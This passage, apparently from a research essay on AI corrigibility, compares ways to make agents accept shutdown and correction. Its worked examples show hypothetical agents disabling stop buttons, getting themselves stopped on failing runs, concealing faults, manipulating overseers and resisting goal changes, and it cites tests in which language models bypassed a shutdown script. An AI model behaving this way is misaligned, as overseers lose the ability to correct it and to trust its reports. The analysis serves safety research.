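| Floor of 0.95, re-imposed | 95 percent of the time, at any d | 95 percent of the time, at any d |

The maximizer resists more readily than before, because it now incurs d only when the button would otherwise have stopped it. An agent with a floor set at the start has already allowed for some shutdowns in its plan, so at a q of 0.04 it accepts this shutdown. If the floor is re-imposed, the agent resists, because its chance of success has just fallen to zero and must return to 0.95. A test in which nobody tried to use the button would make this agent look safe, because it leaves the button alone until somebody does.

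*Revisiting the shutdown problem* reviews tests of current language models. In the most comprehensive one, some models often bypassed a shutdown script to finish a harmless task, but later work found that clearer instructions stopped this.

### Counting shutdown as success

A designer might try to remove the incentive to resist by rewriting the floor. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) lists requirements for a solution for a utility maximizer. The agent should shut down when someone presses the shutdown button and have no incentive to prevent or cause the press. Any helpers it builds should also obey shutdown commands. Otherwise, the agent should pursue its normal goal.

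One way to try to make an agent accept shutdown is to give it some utility for shutting down after the button is pressed. If this utility is too low, the agent acts to prevent the press, and if it is too high, the agent acts to cause it. In the stop-button model, a maximizer with a price of 20 is indifferent to the press only if a shutdown is worth exactly 20. Setting the value too high can be dangerous, because an agent that can't reach its own button might deliberately cause harm so that people will press it.

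The equivalent for a constrained agent is to count shutdown as success. Suppose the robot now incurs a penalty of 1 if it carries out the task and none if the overseer stops it at the start. The robot can also press its own shutdown button without penalty. It then meets its success floor by pressing the button every time and never does the task.

Partial credit works better but requires tuning. If a shutdown counts as three-quarters of a success and q is 0.2, leaving the button alone scores 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.95. This exactly meets the floor, so the robot does its work. If q falls to 0.04, the score rises to 0.99. The robot can then press its own button on one job in six and still average 0.95, while completing only 80 percent of its jobs.

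In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose making shutdown the agent's only final goal and putting it out of reach. For example, the shutdown button could be in a safe that the agent can open only by cracking a code, and people could offer access in exchange for work. If the agent learned to hack, it would open the safe and switch itself off. Unlike the robot with the parcel, it would also have no reason to keep checking whether it had succeeded, because as long as it was running, it would know it hadn't shut down.

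Goldstein and Robinson accept that an agent with the goal of being shut down might manipulate people into switching it off. For example, one that makes pictures of cute animals might start producing disturbing ones. They reply that designers could learn from such failures and make misbehavior a less effective route to shutdown than doing the work. The hope is that limited ambition will keep the agent safe, since an agent whose goal is easy to reach has little use for dangerous means. But the agent may not accept correction. Goldstein and Robinson concede that it may resist attempts to remove its shutdown goal, because without that goal it would be less likely to shut down.

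### Ignoring the runs that people stop

The floor could instead apply only to runs that the overseer doesn't stop. In the stop-button model, all of those runs succeed, so the robot meets any floor without touching the button. Many ordinary preferences seem to depend on requests in a similar way. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* gives the example of a dog that wants to eat something disgusting but drops it when its owner asks.

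The most similar method for utility maximizers is utility indifference. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines someone guarding an AI with a finger on a detonator. The AI would normally have a reason to take control of the detonator or the guard, but not if it were indifferent to the explosion. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyze, an agent that is shut down receives the utility it would have expected if nobody had pressed the shutdown button. It therefore gains nothing by preventing people from pressing the button, and it acts as if nobody ever will.

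That gives the agent an incentive to get shut down when things go badly. In one of their examples, the agent gets a utility of 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if tails, for an average of 5. It can build an arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. Then the only runs without a shutdown are those where the coin lands heads, so the agent values building the arm at 10.

A constrained agent can use the same trick. Suppose a job fails a tenth of the time, the robot can see each failure coming, and at least 95 percent of unstopped runs must succeed. To meet that requirement, the robot could work harder, or it could get itself stopped on 53 percent of the failing runs. The remaining failures would be 4.7 percent of all runs, so the success rate among unstopped runs would be 0.9/(0.9 + 0.047), just above 0.95. The robot also has a reason to keep the overseer from stopping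 runs that are going well. If the overseer stopped a fifth of all runs, all of them about to succeed, the success rate among the others would fall to 0.7/0.8, or 0.875.

Soares and colleagues suggest that counterfactual reasoning might solve this problem. The floor would apply to the success rate that the robot's plan would have had if nobody could stop the robot. Getting stopped on failing runs would no longer help the robot meet the floor, because those runs would still count as failures. Disabling the button wouldn't help either. The cost would have to be calculated the same way, because otherwise an early shutdown would lower it.

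*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) takes a related approach to goals that people may want to update. The agent predicts its reward for each action on the assumption that it can prevent updates without losing any reward. *Defining corrigible and useful goals*, a forum post on the proposal, explains that preventing an update then has the same predicted reward as accepting it, so a small bonus for accepting makes the agent prefer to accept. A commenter noted that the method suits agents that estimate the value of each action, whereas most current training adjusts the agent's behavior directly. According to the abstract of a later version of *Corrigibility Transformation*, the method works for nearly any goal without reducing performance.

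An agent that plans as if nobody will press the button also has no reason to keep the button working. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that writes software for heavy machinery on a building site. Under utility indifference, it won't accept the slightest inconvenience to make the machines obey a shutdown command. A constrained agent with a counterfactual floor would do the same. If machines with a stop function cost 0.01 more, it would choose machines without one.

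### Relative floors and stop rules

A relative floor helps only if the robot can't disable the button. In that case, each expected shutdown lowers the best achievable probability of success, and the floor falls with it. If the robot can disable the button, the best achievable probability is still 1, so a relative floor of 0.95 is the same as a plain floor of 0.95.

The designer could calculate the best achievable probability using only plans that leave the button alone. When q is 0.2, the relative floor would then be 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76, and the robot could meet it without resisting. This works at every q, but the designer has to specify which plans count as leaving the button alone, and must exclude plans that persuade or distract the overseer so that the button isn't pressed. Most of the protection comes from that specification rather than from the floor.

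A rule that the agent must stop when it can't reach its floor has the same gap. The robot can reach 0.95 by disabling the button, so the rule never applies. If the designer limits the robot to plans that leave the button alone, the rule stops it from starting whenever q is above 0.05. At a q of 0.2, for example, the robot doesn't start, although the overseer would have let it finish four jobs out of five.

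### Changing the agent's floor or goal

Correction can be harder to accept than shutdown, because a corrected agent keeps acting, but toward a different goal. If the overseer gives the robot a new destination, the robot fails at its original goal. The stop-button model applies unchanged, with q as the chance of a new destination.

Changes to the floor are less straightforward. Take a robot with a floor of 0.98 and the original two routes, the certain *a* and the riskier, lower-cost *b*. The overseer may change the floor before the robot chooses a route, and the robot will then follow the new floor. Suppose the robot's plan must still satisfy the original floor overall. Without any change, its expected cost is 1.6.

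| Possible change | Chance of the change | Success needed when the floor stays the same | Extra expected cost of allowing the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the floor to 1 | 0.5 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Raise the floor to 1 | 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.19 |
| Lower the floor to 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.989 | 0.09 |
| Lower the floor to 0.9 | 0.3 | more than 1 | the original floor is out of reach |

In the top row the robot doesn't resist, but it offsets the correction by taking more risks whenever the overseer leaves the floor unchanged. Its overall success rate remains 0.98, which is presumably not what the overseer wanted. In the bottom row it resists no matter how much it must give up, because it would fall short even if it took route *a* every time the floor stayed the same. A maximizer with a price of 20 would also object to the lower floor, but it would give up no more than about 0.28 to prevent a 30 percent chance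 of the change.

An overseer who tries to make the agent less ambitious can face stronger resistance than one who tries to make it more ambitious. The designer could avoid this by judging each run by the floor in force at the time. But a floor of 0.9 is easier to meet than one of 0.98, by about 0.65 in this example, so the agent would then have a reason to persuade the overseer to lower it.

### Reporting faults

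People can correct only the faults they know about. Suppose the robot discovers a fault in itself. The overseer will press the button with probability 0.04 if the robot says nothing and 0.2 if it reports the fault, so the robot's chance of success is 0.96 if it conceals the fault and 0.8 if it reports it. To meet a success floor of 0.95, it has to conceal the fault at least 94 percent of the time, since 0.8 + 0.16 × 0.94 is about 0.95. A maximizer that gives success a weight of 20 conceals the fault whenever doing so lowers the rest of its score by less than 20 × 0.16 = 3.2.

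If a report would raise the probability to only 0.05, the constrained agent has no reason either to conceal the fault or to report it, so it stays silent if reporting takes any effort. If the floor is re-imposed, the agent may also avoid checking itself for faults, much as Blau's planner avoided information.

Soares and colleagues doubt that penalties for deception would solve this. An agent that knows its programmers intended a different goal still benefits if they believe it has the one they intended. A penalty gives it a reason to look for ways of influencing them that don't count as deception under their definition. Soares and colleagues argue that a system that searches this way is dangerous even if the search is likely to fail. For a constrained agent below its floor, the penalty would have even less effect, because the agent will accept any penalty to reach the floor.

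### Making corrigibility a separate requirement

An agent that cares only about where it ends up can't strictly prefer to accept correction. Suppose a robot can end up at A, B or C, and its overseer plans to correct it so that it goes to A. If the robot disables the correction, it can still go to A, but it can also go to B or C. Accepting the correction is therefore never better for the robot, and is equally good only if the robot values neither B nor C more than A. To be willing to accept correction toward any of the three, the robot would have to value them all equally, and so would have no goal.

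A success floor relaxes this slightly. A robot that must reach C with probability at least 0.95 can let the overseer send it elsewhere up to one time in twenty. It can accept more correction than that only if its goal includes something besides its destination.

In *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, Byrnes proposes an agent that scores each plan on how well it achieves the task and on how well it fits the concept "the humans will remain in control". That concept covers the whole course of a plan, so taking power from people now and returning it much later would violate it, even if the final state looked fine. Byrnes expects such an agent to avoid building uncontrollable successors, because any plan to do so would score badly.

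This makes corrigibility a separate criterion. If the agent takes a weighted average of the task score and the control score, as Byrnes suggests it might, a large enough gain on the task can outweigh a loss of control. A commenter said the proposal was too abstract to test and that Byrnes should write down the control score for a toy environment. Byrnes agrees that it is an open question how the agent would learn the concept and apply it in unfamiliar situations.

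Åslund and Carey (2019), in *Corrigibility as Constrained Optimisation*, replace the weighted sum with a constraint. They assume that the agent can't influence the button and ask how to keep it able to shut down. In a weighted sum, if the utility of the agent's normal task has no upper limit, a mistake in that utility can outweigh any fixed value placed on shutdown. Their agent instead considers only actions that keep its probability of being able to shut down high enough, then picks the best of these for its task. They add that a constraint suits shutdown because preparing for it takes limited resources. Preparing to pursue a new goal might take unlimited resources, so a similar constraint for correction could leave nothing for the agent's current task.

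Their agent has a floor on its ability to shut down, whereas a success-constrained agent has a floor on success at its task. The two can conflict. Suppose the stop button must work with probability at least 0.99, and the robot also has a success floor of 0.95. If q is 0.2 and the button takes priority, the robot can disable the button on at most 1 percent of runs, which limits its success probability to 0.802. If its fallback rule is to maximize success, it will disable the button on that full 1 percent. Requiring the button to work with certainty would prevent this, but the robot could then keep checking the button forever. Soares and colleagues warn similarly about agents that preserve their shutdown behavior at all costs.

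Thornley is exploring another approach, which trains agents to have incomplete preferences. An agent with complete preferences either prefers one of any two options or is indifferent between them. Suppose such an agent discovers between 0 and 5 facts before it shuts down, either early or late, and always prefers more facts when the timing is the same. If its preferences are also consistent, it can be indifferent in at most 6 of the 36 pairings of an early shutdown with a late one. In the other 30 or more, it has a reason to influence the shutdown button.

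An agent with incomplete preferences can instead have a gap between two options, meaning that it doesn't prefer either one but isn't indifferent between them. A slight improvement to one option breaks indifference but doesn't necessarily close a gap. At a q of 0.04, the robot with a floor of 0.95 is indifferent to the button's effect on its success, so if the button's receiver uses a little battery power, the robot removes the receiver to save 0.01. A gap between early and late shutdown could prevent this without limiting the agent's ambition on its task, so Thornley's approach treats corrigibility as a separate condition on preferences.

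*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also argues for incomplete preferences. It models shutdown as a game in which an AI assistant can defer to a person, block its own shutdown or cause it. The "non-Archimedean" utilities in its title rank goods so that no amount of a lower-ranked good makes up for the loss of a higher-ranked one.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* develops the ranking furthest. It starts from a proof that no single reward can meet all five requirements of Soares and colleagues in every environment that has an off switch, a way to tamper with the reward, and catastrophes the reward fails to penalize. It therefore gives the agent five separate objectives, ranked from highest to lowest: waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects,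 and doing the task.

The agent adds up these objectives with weights far enough apart to enforce the ranking, which is possible because the task's value has an upper limit. If the task is worth at most 20 and has a weight of 1, weights of 83, 43, 42 and 41 for the other four objectives satisfy the paper's conditions, with its remaining constant at the most favorable value. In a single round of the game, the best policy is then always to wait for approval, however likely the person is to refuse. If the agent makes errors in learning its objectives or in planning, the paper's upper bound on the probability of a safety failure grows in proportion to those errors.

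The protection is weaker for correction. The truthfulness objective requires every message to be true, but it doesn't require the agent to send any, so an agent that says nothing about a fault fully satisfies it. The objective of avoiding irreversible effects can also penalize the agent for causing people to change its values. This discourages manipulation, but it may also discourage the agent from volunteering a reason to correct it.

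Accepting shutdown also helps only if people use the shutdown button well. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) define a variant of corrigibility called shutdown instructability and show that it protects users from harm. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* uses their result to show that its own agent does no harm on average. That conclusion assumes that the overseer switches the agent off whenever continuing looks worse than stopping, and that immediate shutdown isn't harmful in itself.

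A success floor could replace the task objective at the bottom of such a ranking. With q = 0.2, the robot would then leave the button alone and succeed 80 percent of the time. It would miss its floor of 0.95, but its fallback rule could choose only among plans that the higher objectives allow.
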